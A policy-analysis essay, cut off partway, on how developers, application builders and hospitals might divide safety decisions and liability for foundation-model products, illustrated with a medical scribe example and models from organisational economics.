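# Dividing Safety Responsibility Between AI Model Developers and the Firms That Deploy Their Models

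## The firms in the chain and the safety decisions they make

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that firms can adapt to many uses. Its developer is the firm that trains and releases it. Most people use a foundation model through a product that another firm has built or bought, and any firm that puts someone else's model to use is a deployer. A deployer may be an application builder, which adapts a model into a product and supplies it to others, or a using organisation, such as a hospital or bank, which runs a finished product in its own work. Other sources define these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) keeps "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model and calls the hospital or bank the "user", and EU law has its own definitions. Developers, application builders and using organisations all make choices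 that affect whether the product harms anyone, and people disagree about which firm should make which choices.

### One product, from training to patient

In a hypothetical example, a small medical software firm builds a product on a large developer's model, and a hospital uses it to turn what doctors write or dictate into a summary for the record and a letter for the patient. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* uses a very similar example to show how two firms split the work of safety. Similar products called ambient scribes, which record the consultation itself and draft the note from it, are already common. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 of them are in use across the health service in England.

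The chain starts with the developer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training, in which the developer hides words in a huge body of text and has the model fill in the blanks until it has an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and decline some requests, tests it and releases it. The developer may do all this without considering specific uses, such as writing discharge letters.

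A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, owns the computers on which the model runs. Nearly all AI deployments depend on such firms for computing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). The medical software firm writes the instructions that go to the model with each note, builds the screen that the doctor sees, and tests and sells the product. The hospital connects the product to the patient records, chooses which clinics will use it and trains the staff. A doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The patient receives the letter but takes no part in any of these steps.

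Actual chains are more complicated. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, searched public documents for their dealings with other organisations, and found about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as a network because the same firm often appears in several places. OpenAI does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. A cloud host may also train models and sell applications. The hospital can buy a scribe from a specialist or through the supplier of its patient-record system, and the second route puts another firm's decisions between the hospital and the model.

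### Four ways to obtain a model

What the software firm can do about safety depends a good deal on how it got the model. Two techniques matter here. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives ahead of each request, for example to summarise only what the note contains and to keep every negative finding. It leaves the model itself as it was. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output. Wang and colleagues point out that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know that anyone has fine-tuned it or why. (Whether the developer's safeguards survive the process is a separate matter.)

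The simplest route is the developer's own interface. The software firm's program sends a note over the internet to servers that the developer controls, which send back a summary. The firm writes the system prompt, chooses among the available model versions, decides what other information to send and can filter the output. It can see the inputs and outputs but not the parameters or training data. Because the developer handles every request, it can look for misuse and cut a customer off, within any privacy terms it has agreed to.

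A firm can also rent the same model from a cloud host. It can change and see roughly the same things, but its contract may be with the host, and how much of the traffic the developer can inspect depends on the developer's arrangement with the host. Where the model is hosted matters to a hospital for reasons besides misuse. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists lack of control over data handling as a risk of externally hosted models, but warns that models on the hospital's own premises carry risks too.

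Through a fine-tuning service, the software firm uploads examples, perhaps thousands of notes with good summaries, and the developer or host trains a private version of the model on them. This changes the model more deeply than a prompt can, but the firm normally cannot inspect or download the altered parameters. Even if the firm treats fine-tuning as its own safety decision, it depends on the provider to keep offering the service. In May 2026, OpenAI barred organisations that had never fine-tuned from starting, and in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can continue training until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and can use the resulting models until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Tessl, a software vendor, notes on its blog that customers can still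 fine-tune Google's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

Open weights are the other extreme. The developer publishes the parameters, and the software firm downloads them, runs the model on its own machines and can change anything about it, including the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The firm can see every parameter, though this tells it little about what data the developer used. The developer cannot see how the model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards. A software firm that doesn't want to run the model itself can rent it from a host that had no part in training it. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* finds that the United States, China and France lead in developing these models, while the largest offerings come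 from hosts in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. The host that runs the model for the hospital may therefore be in a different country from the developer and have no dealings with it.

### Twelve safety decisions

The Fast Company article assigns decisions about training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation to the model maker, and decisions about clinical validation, fine-tuning, human review and error monitoring to the medical software firm. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the hospital and several important decisions. The table below lists the decisions roughly in the order they arise.

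| Decision | What someone has to settle | In the medical-notes product |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learns from and what to leave out | How much clinical language the model has met |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model should decline | Whether a psychiatric note about an overdose gets a summary or a refusal |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether the model could help with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack, and what result should block release | No bearing on the notes, though the hospital runs the same model |
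| Release | Whether to release, and whether as open weights | How much the software firm can see and change |
| Access terms | Who may use the model, and for what | Whether the terms permit medical use |
| Misuse monitoring | What to watch for, and when to suspend a customer | Whether anyone notices a stolen hospital login |
| Choice of use | What job the product is for | Summaries only, or suggested diagnoses as well |
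| Tool permissions | What the system may do without asking | Draft a note, or also save it and order tests |
| Domain testing | How to test the product on the real task, and what error rate is tolerable | Trials on the hospital's own specialties and patients |
| Human review | Who checks the output, and when | A doctor signs each summary before it enters the record |
| Acceptance of model updates | Whether and when to move to a new version | Running old notes through the new model first |
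| Incident response | Who takes reports, who can switch the product off, who must hear of it | What happens after a wrong drug name |

Some of these decisions, such as the choice of use, can determine whether a product is regulated as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but a scribe with the same functions is one if the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The software firm thus decides, partly by how it describes the product, whether device regulation applies. Tool permissions can also make a scribe a device. The MHRA counts a scribe as one if it saves its own transcripts without review, works out which follow-up tests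 the patient needs and orders them.

Changes to a model's access terms can disable every product that depends on it. The Fast Company article recounts that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. Any product that ran only on those models would have stopped working, however well its builder had tested it.

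*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) provides evidence on domain testing and human review from a two-month hospital pilot at the University of California, Davis. In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts. Of the graded drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented material, and 5.3% (19 drafts) had an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. These rates are a poor guide to current products because the pilot ran in the summer of 2024 on models that are now old, and volunteers graded notes of their own visits. The variation in how physicians review drafts has probably changed less. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the scribe's words, while another changed 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with usable editing data, physicians left 143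 exactly as the scribe wrote them. Physicians may have read those notes and found nothing to change, since two-thirds of the graded drafts raised no concern, but a hospital policy that "a doctor reviews every note" leaves open how carefully each doctor does so.

The editing data came from the vendor, and technical problems kept the hospital from getting it for most notes. NHS England's guidance tells hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's, apparently to address this sort of dependence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that downstream firms report serious faults and incidents to the model's provider, which may be the only party able to correct the model itself.

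### Three meanings of responsibility

Saying that a firm is responsible for one of these decisions can mean that it has the right to make the decision, which others must then carry out. It can also mean that the firm has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm, or that it must pay for harm after it happens. People easily confuse these meanings. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells NHS organisations that they "remain responsible" for safe deployment, which could mean any of the three.

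Surveys about responsibility have the same ambiguity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts ranked general-purpose AI developers highest, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of capability (who can act), obligation (who should act) and causal influence (whose inaction allows the harm). That definition may be good enough for ranking risks, but a high score for developers is compatible with very different ways of dividing the twelve decisions, and it doesn't settle who compensates the patient.

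A real error shows how much the meanings can differ. Stanciuc describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe dropped the first word. Suppose the medical-notes product makes the same error because the developer has retired the old model and replaced it with one that writes more concise summaries.

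The developer had the right to retire the old model, but much of the duty to take care fell to those further down the chain. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before they switch. NHS England expects the supplier to have a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe, and expects the hospital to prepare another for its own use of the product. Clinicians are supposed to check the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England warns that if a patient sues, liability may default to the hospital when nobody can establish which party is liable or when the supplier has too little cover. The hospital's duty of care to its patients is non-delegable, meaning that it can hire others to do the work but cannot hand over the duty. In this scenario the hospital pays first, although the developer chose to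 retire the model and the software firm had the best chance to catch the effect. The hospital can still pursue the supplier afterwards, and a clear contract helps, but NHS England calls this area of liability "largely uncharted".

It can be acceptable for one party to make the decisions and another to pay for the consequences. Insurers, for example, pay for accidents they did not cause. The split is more worrying when the party that pays has little influence over the party that decides. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has raised a similar concern about AI scribes. It objects that the regulator's position leaves the burden with individual clinicians and hospital trusts, when regulating scribes as medical devices would have shared it.

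Views differ on which of the twelve decisions developers should make, which deployers should make, and whether the duties to take care and to pay should follow those decisions. The *Standards Profile* gives a task to any firm with enough information, capability or opportunity to act on it, or with substantially more than the others have. This test is sensible, but several firms can pass it for the same task. There are also three broader views. The first places most responsibility on developers, because some faults are best fixed once, in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which every downstream firm would otherwise have to guard against separately. The second places it on deployers, because the harm depends on how the model is used. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that rules should generally attach to applications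 and their consequences, though they do not excuse developers altogether. The third would bind both, on the reasoning that each firm adjusts its effort to what the law requires of the other. In the game-theoretic model that the Fast Company article describes, a weak safety requirement on the application builder alone can leave the product less safe than no requirement.

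## What organizational economics says about who should decide

Economists have long studied who should decide when one party knows more and another has more at stake. Most of this work concerns bosses and subordinates, or head offices and their divisions, and nearly all of it predates foundation models. It still helps with the twelve decisions because it breaks the question into smaller ones: what each party knows, how difficult that knowledge is to pass on, how hard each party will work to learn more, and how closely their goals align.

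### Knowledge that is costly to pass on

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning because no planner could have all the facts needed to work out where every machine and ship should go. Someone on a quay knows that a freighter is leaving half empty, and someone on a factory floor knows that a machine is idle. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date and is no longer useful once it is combined into statistics. Hayek concluded that society has to leave these decisions to the people on the spot.

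Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, applied the argument to firms. They call knowledge specific when it is hard to transfer between people, and general when it is easy to transfer, as prices and quantities are. Knowledge counts as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so a student who buys a physics book has not received the knowledge in it until they understand it. A decision right is the right to decide on an action and to take it. An organisation can bring knowledge and decision rights together by sending the knowledge to whoever holds the right, or by giving the right to whoever has the knowledge. When the knowledge is hard to transfer, giving away the right is usually more efficient.

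Jensen and Meckling point out that sending one crucial fact in advance requires knowing in advance that it will be crucial. This is a problem even when the fact is short and easy to send. In the case of the patient whose scribe turned "null demyelination" into demyelination, anyone could have warned the developer in one sentence that "null" in a test result means that the test found nothing. But without knowing that this fact would matter, the hospital would have to take on the much larger task of sending every abbreviation, habit and local rule that might trip up a summary, most of which the developer would never use.

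Jensen and Meckling also count scientific knowledge as specific, so this reasoning doesn't favour only the deployer. Scientific knowledge applies everywhere, unlike knowledge of a particular freighter, but it is still hard to pass on because the recipient has to learn the science. A developer's understanding of how a change in training alters a model's behaviour is knowledge of this sort. When a decision needs both that understanding and, say, a hospital's knowledge of its patients, the rule that rights should follow knowledge doesn't settle who should decide. Jensen and Meckling regard such cases as especially hard, and their example is a new product that needs the combined knowledge of people in marketing, manufacturing and research.

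Assigning decision rights means working out who should hold each right and making sure that the holder, who has interests of its own, uses it well. In a market, ownership solves both problems. People who can make good use of an asset tend to buy it, and an owner who misuses it bears the fall in its value. Inside a firm, a machine operator may run the machine but can't sell it and keep the money, so managers have to assign the rights, measure how well they are used, and reward or punish the holders. Jensen and Meckling draw the choice as two cost curves. As a decision moves down from the chief executive, the cost of poor information falls and the cost of conflicting objectives rises. The best level for the decision is the one where the sum of the two costs is lowest. Even at that level, poor information and conflicting objectives still lead to some bad decisions.

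If dispersed knowledge always favoured decentralisation, large firms would hardly exist, as Foss and Foss (2008) observe in *Hayekian Knowledge Problems in Organizational Theory*. They argue that a boss needs to know less than Hayek's followers suppose, partly because a boss can order a result and leave the method to the employee. Similarly, a developer could require a medical product to keep its error rate below a set limit without knowing anything about the wards. It would still need to know enough to tell whether the product had met that limit.

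*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) raises a more recent challenge. It argues that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and gives the head office the capacity to process it all. In the paper's model, local managers should own the assets as long as their knowledge cannot be transferred. Once it can, the case for central ownership gets stronger, and central ownership is sure to be better if the gain from running the assets together is large compared with what a manager can achieve alone. For instance, if a manager working alone gets only 20% of the value that extra effort would produce with headquarters' help, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the return on that effort by more than 60%. This weakens the point about foresight, because if a system can read every record, there is less need to know in advance which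 one matters. But the point still has some force, because much of what a hospital knows about a scribe, such as which doctors sign drafts without reading them, may never enter a record that the developer can see.

### The effort to become informed

The arguments above assume that people already have the relevant knowledge. Often they have to acquire it, and whether they make the effort depends on who will decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard model of this. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a question will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, which leaves the subordinate with real authority and the superior with only formal authority.

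The model has a principal and an agent. Suppose the principal is the developer, the agent is the medical software firm, and they have to choose among several settings for how the product treats psychiatric notes that mention an overdose. At first neither firm can tell the settings apart, and at least one is bad enough that neither firm would choose at random. The principal's favourite setting is worth *B* to it, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to the agent. Each can put effort into finding out what the settings are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and the effort required, *g*P(*E*) and *g*A(*e*), rises ever more steeply as these probabilities increase.

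The principal and the agent may disagree about the best setting. On average, the principal receives only a fraction α of *B* when the agent gets its favourite, and the agent receives a fraction β of *b* when the principal gets its favourite. These fractions measure congruence. In the simplest version, only two settings are worth considering, each party gains from just one of them, and α and β both equal the probability that the two parties gain from the same one.

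If the principal keeps the authority and learns what the settings are worth, it picks its own favourite. If it learns nothing and the agent succeeds, it approves the agent's proposal, since something is better than nothing. If the principal delegates, the order reverses. An informed agent picks its own favourite and nobody can overrule it, while an uninformed agent accepts the principal's suggestion. The payoffs are:

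| | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps authority | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*P(*E*) | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*A(*e*) |
| Principal delegates | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*P(*E*) | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*A(*e*) |

If nobody's effort changed, delegation could only hurt the principal. Authority would be worth *Ee*(1 − α)*B* to it, the difference between its payoffs with and without authority. Who holds the formal right matters only when both parties are informed and they disagree. But effort does change, because an agent that expects its principal to overrule it has less reason to study the question. Delegating encourages the agent's initiative, but the principal gives up some control.

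To put numbers on this, let *B* and *b* both equal 1, let the costs be *E*² and *e*², and let α and β be equal. When the principal keeps authority, its best effort is (1 − α*e*)/2 and the agent's is (1 − *E*)/2. Solving the two together, and doing the same for delegation, gives these results:

| Congruence | Who has authority | Principal's effort | Agent's effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
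|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Principal | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | Principal | 0.355 | 0.323 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| 0.9 | Agent | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.423 | 0.416 |

At a congruence of 0.5 the principal does better by keeping the decision, and at 0.9 it does slightly better by giving it away. The switch comes at about 0.70. (At exactly 1 the choice makes no difference, because the two never disagree.)

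The principal switches to delegating because it then has less work to do, even though the decision gets slightly worse from its point of view. The two parties are symmetric in this example, so when the principal delegates, the agent works harder and the principal eases off by the same amount, leaving the chance that at least one of them becomes informed unchanged. At a congruence of 0.9, the principal's benefit from the decision falls from about 0.542 to 0.527, but its effort costs fall further, from 0.126 to 0.104. Other costs and stakes would give other results, but a developer's wish to leave a decision to its customers is weak evidence that the customers will make it better.

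A developer also has many customers. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal that oversees many agents and whose cost depends on its total effort. Suppose that it has ten agents, its cost is the square of its total effort, and congruence is 0.5. The principal becomes informed about each agent's question only about 4% of the time, compared with 43% when it has one agent, while each agent's own success rate rises from 29% to 48%. The principal still holds every formal right, but with efforts held fixed, each right is worth only about 0.009, down from 0.061. On these assumptions, a developer with thousands of customers could reserve a veto over every product but approve almost everything in practice. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always in the principal's interest, because an overworked principal can credibly promise not to interfere. Urgency similarly makes the principal more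 likely to approve a decision after a cursory look.

A subordinate may also hold back what it already knows, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. In the model, the subordinate shares its knowledge only if β is greater than *e*, meaning that it gains more from an informed superior than it loses in influence. With the costs used here, that requires a congruence above about 0.27. In the basic model, an agent that has the authority itself can't be overruled and always gains from telling the principal what it knows. So a developer that insists on approving its customers' settings may hear less about their products, at least from customers whose interests are far from its own.

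Aghion and Tirole get a simpler rule when they leave effort aside. The principal should give up decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to itself, and keep those where it cannot trust the agent or where the agent can trust it. They think this fits how companies behave. Head offices tend to keep decisions about advertising and long-term investment, which affect the whole firm, and leave purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. The layout of a discharge letter resembles purchasing. A customer's use of a model for cyberattacks is closer to advertising and long-term investment, since it can damage the developer and all its other customers.

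Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop it afterwards at some cost. If that cost is greater than the principal's loss from a minor disagreement but less than its loss from a serious one, the principal will step in only over serious disagreements. A developer that lets customers launch what they like but can suspend them for misuse has this kind of arrangement, provided it still controls access to the model.

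In the model, more oversight by the principal makes the agent work less, because the agent is searching for a good option that nobody yet knows. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with situations such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what the wrong action is and more checking makes people behave better. Safety work includes both, so this result applies to only part of it. Finding out how a scribe fails on a stroke ward is a search, and a developer that dictated the answer could discourage the firm from looking. Making sure the firm ran the tests it promised is a matter of checking, and giving the firm more freedom to decide is unlikely to help with that.

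### Asking for a report instead

If the developer asks the software firm what it has learned and then decides for itself, the firm will word its answer to influence the decision, because it has an interest in the outcome. This is a reason to let the firm decide instead.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what a receiver can learn from an informed sender who has somewhat different aims and can say anything without penalty. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. A range can be credible when an exact figure can't, because the receiver would adjust any exact figure for the sender's bias, and the sender would then shade it further.

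In the usual textbook case, a number called the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It might represent how permissive the overdose setting should be from the developer's point of view. The developer's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the state. The software firm knows the state but wants a setting 0.1 higher.

With a bias of 0.1, the firm's report can distinguish at most two ranges, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The developer chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a firm that observes exactly 0.3 would like a setting of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A range of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the expected loss, so the total for the two ranges is about 0.031. If the developer ignored the firm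 and always chose 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.083. If it let the firm decide, the setting would always be 0.1 too high, and the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of the loss when the developer decides based on the firm's report.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds quite widely. A principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the textbook case the pattern looks like this:

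| Bias | Loss if the agent decides | Loss if the principal decides on the agent's report | Loss if the principal decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The agent's report becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25, but delegating is the principal's better choice at any bias below about 0.29. Above that, the principal does better to decide without the agent's information. So a conflict of interest alone does not justify taking a decision away from deployers. The choice also depends on how large the conflict is and how uncertain the developer would be.

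A veto doesn't necessarily help either. Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because the agent chooses its proposals with the veto in mind. Limits that the principal sets in advance are more promising. If the developer in the textbook case lets the firm choose any setting up to 0.9, the developer's expected loss falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. The cap binds only when the state is high, where it stops the firm from going too far. Limits can also encourage an agent to gather information. Ball and Gao (2024) show that when an agent has to acquire its information, the best set of permitted choices can have a gap in it as well as a cap. The gap makes staying uninformed less attractive to the agent. A developer might, for example, refuse to offer a moderate default, so that the software firm has to find out whether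 its users need something stricter or looser.

These results depend on the agent knowing the state perfectly or being able to learn it, and on the principal having no control over what the agent knows. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that delegation can lose its advantage if the principal can limit how precise the agent's information is without seeing that information. A developer has some control over what customers learn about its model but almost none over what a hospital learns about its own patients, so this exception seems more likely to matter for knowledge about the model than for knowledge about patients.

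The textbook case also assumes that the developer cannot verify the firm's report. But a hospital can send results from tests that the developer can rerun, and a developer can send evaluations that an outsider can check. Aghion and Tirole call information hard when the other side can verify it without effort or expense. Distorted reports are one reason to delegate, and that reason weakens as information becomes harder in this sense. Firms therefore have a reason to invest in shared tests and audit trails even if they never change who decides.

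### Decisions that have to fit together

The economic models discussed so far treat one decision at a time, but safety decisions about an AI product often have to match. A software firm writes its instructions to suit the current model's behaviour, and they may stop working if the developer changes that behaviour. It would therefore seem natural for one firm to make both decisions.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, found that it is often a mistake to centralize decisions just because they need to be coordinated. Their model has two divisions, each of which makes one decision. A division loses money if its decision fits badly with its local conditions or with the other division's decision. Each manager knows only the conditions in their own division and cares more about its profits than about the other's. The managers either talk to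 each other and then make their own decisions, or report to a headquarters that makes both decisions to maximize total profit.

Headquarters coordinates better, but managers give it distorted information. They know that it will impose a compromise, so they exaggerate how unusual their own conditions are, and they exaggerate more when coordination matters more. Managers are more truthful with each other when coordination matters more, because a mismatch would be costly and each has a good reason to listen and to be believed. One of the paper's examples is General Motors in the 1920s, where the president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee for engineers from different divisions to exchange ideas and left each division's general manager in full control.

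Alonso and colleagues conclude that central decisions are better only if coordination is important and managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions. If managers give their own division no more than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight, decentralisation is better however much coordination matters. The losses below are calculated from their formulas for a total variance of 1 in local conditions. A coordination weight of 1 means that a mismatch between the decisions causes a division the same loss as an equally large mismatch between its own decision and its local conditions.

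| Weight on own division's profits | Weight on coordination | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if the divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.460 | 0.500 |

The last row is awkward for a developer and a deployer. Managers in the same company usually have some stake in the whole, but two separate companies have little reason to care about each other's profits unless a contract gives them one. The weight each puts on its own profits is therefore closer to 100% than to 60%, and in the model a central decision-maker works better for decisions that must match. When decisions hardly interact, it is better to let each firm make its own, as in the second row.

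The central decision-maker in the model is a headquarters that has no profits of its own and aims only to maximize total profit. A developer that decided for both firms would not be neutral in this way. A regulator would come closer, but it would receive the same exaggerated reports from both sides and would probably start with less information than a head office. Another option is to reduce each firm's bias, for example by making it bear part of the other's losses from a mismatch. In the model, this improves both direct communication and the decisions.

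Splitting related decisions between two parties can also improve communication between them. Alonso (2009) considers a principal that gives an agent control over one of two linked activities. If the activities are complements, so that doing more of one makes the other more valuable, the agent may communicate enough better that the principal benefits from sharing control. If they are substitutes, sharing control worsens communication, and the principal should never do it. It therefore matters a good deal whether safety work on the model and on the application are complements or substitutes, and the answer could differ from one hazard to another.

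### Two firms under contract

The theory fits a developer and a deployer less well than it fits a boss and an employee, partly because it isn't obvious which firm is the principal. Aghion and Tirole give that role to the party that proposes the contract and can choose among competing agents. A large developer that offers customers take-it-or-leave-it terms looks like a principal. But the software firm is a paying customer that may be able to switch to another model, and the hospital is in turn the software firm's customer. From the hospital's side, the developer and the software firm are both agents it has hired to help produce notes.

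In the worked example the choice of label has a curious consequence. At a congruence of 0.5, whichever firm holds the authority gets 0.327 and the other gets 0.296, so both would like to hold it. At 0.9 the holder gets 0.416 and the other gets 0.423. Each firm would then rather that the other one decided, since the holder does more of the work. In an organisation a superior can settle the matter. Two independent firms that largely agree might each leave the decision to the other, and nothing in the model makes either of them pick it up. (They may also both do too little because each gets only part of the benefit.)

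A contract between firms also transfers rights differently from an order within a firm. Franchises, which Jensen and Meckling describe as a mixture of firm and market, are probably the closest parallel in the older literature to building on another firm's model. A franchisee pays for the right to run an outlet, keeps the profit left after royalties and can sell the business, so it has good reason to protect the outlet's value. The franchiser limits some of the franchisee's decisions and often has to approve a buyer. A software firm that builds on a developer's model similarly owns its product and profits from it, within the developer's terms of use. The parallel is weaker for open weights because the developer cannot recall them.

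Financial incentives can also do more between firms than within one. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent doesn't respond to financial incentives. In an extension, the agent does respond, and earns a bonus if the project turns out well for the principal. The bonus makes the agent work harder and gives the principal less reason to check, so the agent gains real authority even though the formal right to decide doesn't move. If the bonus is large enough, the agent recommends what the principal wants. Discounts, shared revenue and indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, could have the same effect between a developer and a deployer. Congruence therefore depends partly on contract design, and a value of 0.5 today could change.

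### The people outside the contract

The more serious difficulty is that the payoffs cover only the principal and the agent, not the patient. This simplification is tolerable in most applications to ordinary firms, but safety decisions are largely meant to protect people who are neither developer nor deployer.

High congruence between the firms can then be a bad sign. Suppose that a product has an adjustable level of caution, that patients would be best off if the level matched the state, and that both firms would like it 0.2 lower because caution is slow and expensive. Because the firms agree, the software firm can report truthfully and the developer can delegate without fear, but the level is 0.2 too low whoever decides. With squared losses, the patients lose 0.04. Moving the decision right from one firm to the other doesn't help them; only a rule or a cost imposed from outside would.

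The firms' own choice of who decides can also be worse for patients. Suppose that, on the same scale, the developer wants a setting 0.2 below the patients' ideal and the software firm wants one 0.3 below. The conflict between the firms is 0.1, as in the textbook case, so the developer prefers to delegate and loses 0.01 instead of 0.031. Patients lose 0.3², or 0.09, under delegation. They would lose only about 0.071 if the developer decided using the firm's rough report, because its smaller bias would more than make up for the lost information. If the two biases were swapped, delegation would be better for patients, who would lose 0.04 instead of about 0.121. Patients' losses depend on how far each firm's interests are from theirs, as well as on what each firm knows, but the developer compares the software firm's interests only with its own.

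Some economists do consider effects on others. In *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, Bester treats authority as the right to make decisions that harm or benefit other members of an organisation, and finds that it should go to the member with the highest stake in those decisions. This rule covers only people inside the organisation. If it were extended to everyone affected, the patient would often have the strongest claim, but the patient cannot run clinical trials or read a model's evaluation results.

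Near the end of their paper, Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss who should pay for harm to a third party. They report the established legal view that a principal with direct power to intervene should share the liability if the agent can't afford the damages. They also note growing support among legal specialists for taking real authority into account, so that a parent company or creditor that oversees only a few activities would bear more liability than one that oversees many and knows little about each. By that reasoning, a developer with thousands of customers would bear less liability for any one product than its contractual powers alone might suggest.

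A drawback of this is that a developer could reduce its liability by deliberately knowing less. Basing liability on formal rights also has a drawback, because firms can rearrange those rights. Aghion and Tirole warn that heavy liability for the owners of integrated firms may lead them to split off risky activities that they would do better to keep, and they cite evidence that this happened in the United States after new environmental liability rules. A developer liable for every decision it was entitled to make could similarly sign away decisions it was well placed to make.

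## The case for placing responsibility on model developers

People who want developers to carry more responsibility mostly focus on who should pay for harm. They expect a developer to train, test and release its models more carefully if it has to pay for the harm they cause. A weakness of private bargains between developers and deployers is that neither firm has to consider the patient's losses unless it must compensate the patient.

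At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley compared AI to any other product. If a company makes it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes a fuller case in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model bill. The institute argues that the important safety choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs", and complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model".

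### One repair or a thousand

The economic version of this argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. On this view, the loss should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", whether or not that party did anything wrong. A party that has to pay for an accident will prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper.

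Suppose a model tends to drop words such as "null" when it shortens a text, and a thousand deployers build on it. If nobody acts, the fault will cause $50,000 of harm through each deployer's product. The developer can train the fault out of the model for $2 million, or each deployer can write and test its own filter for $20,000. For simplicity, suppose both remedies work perfectly.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
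|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Each of the 1,000 deployers | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| The developer | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here as long as more than a hundred deployers use the model.

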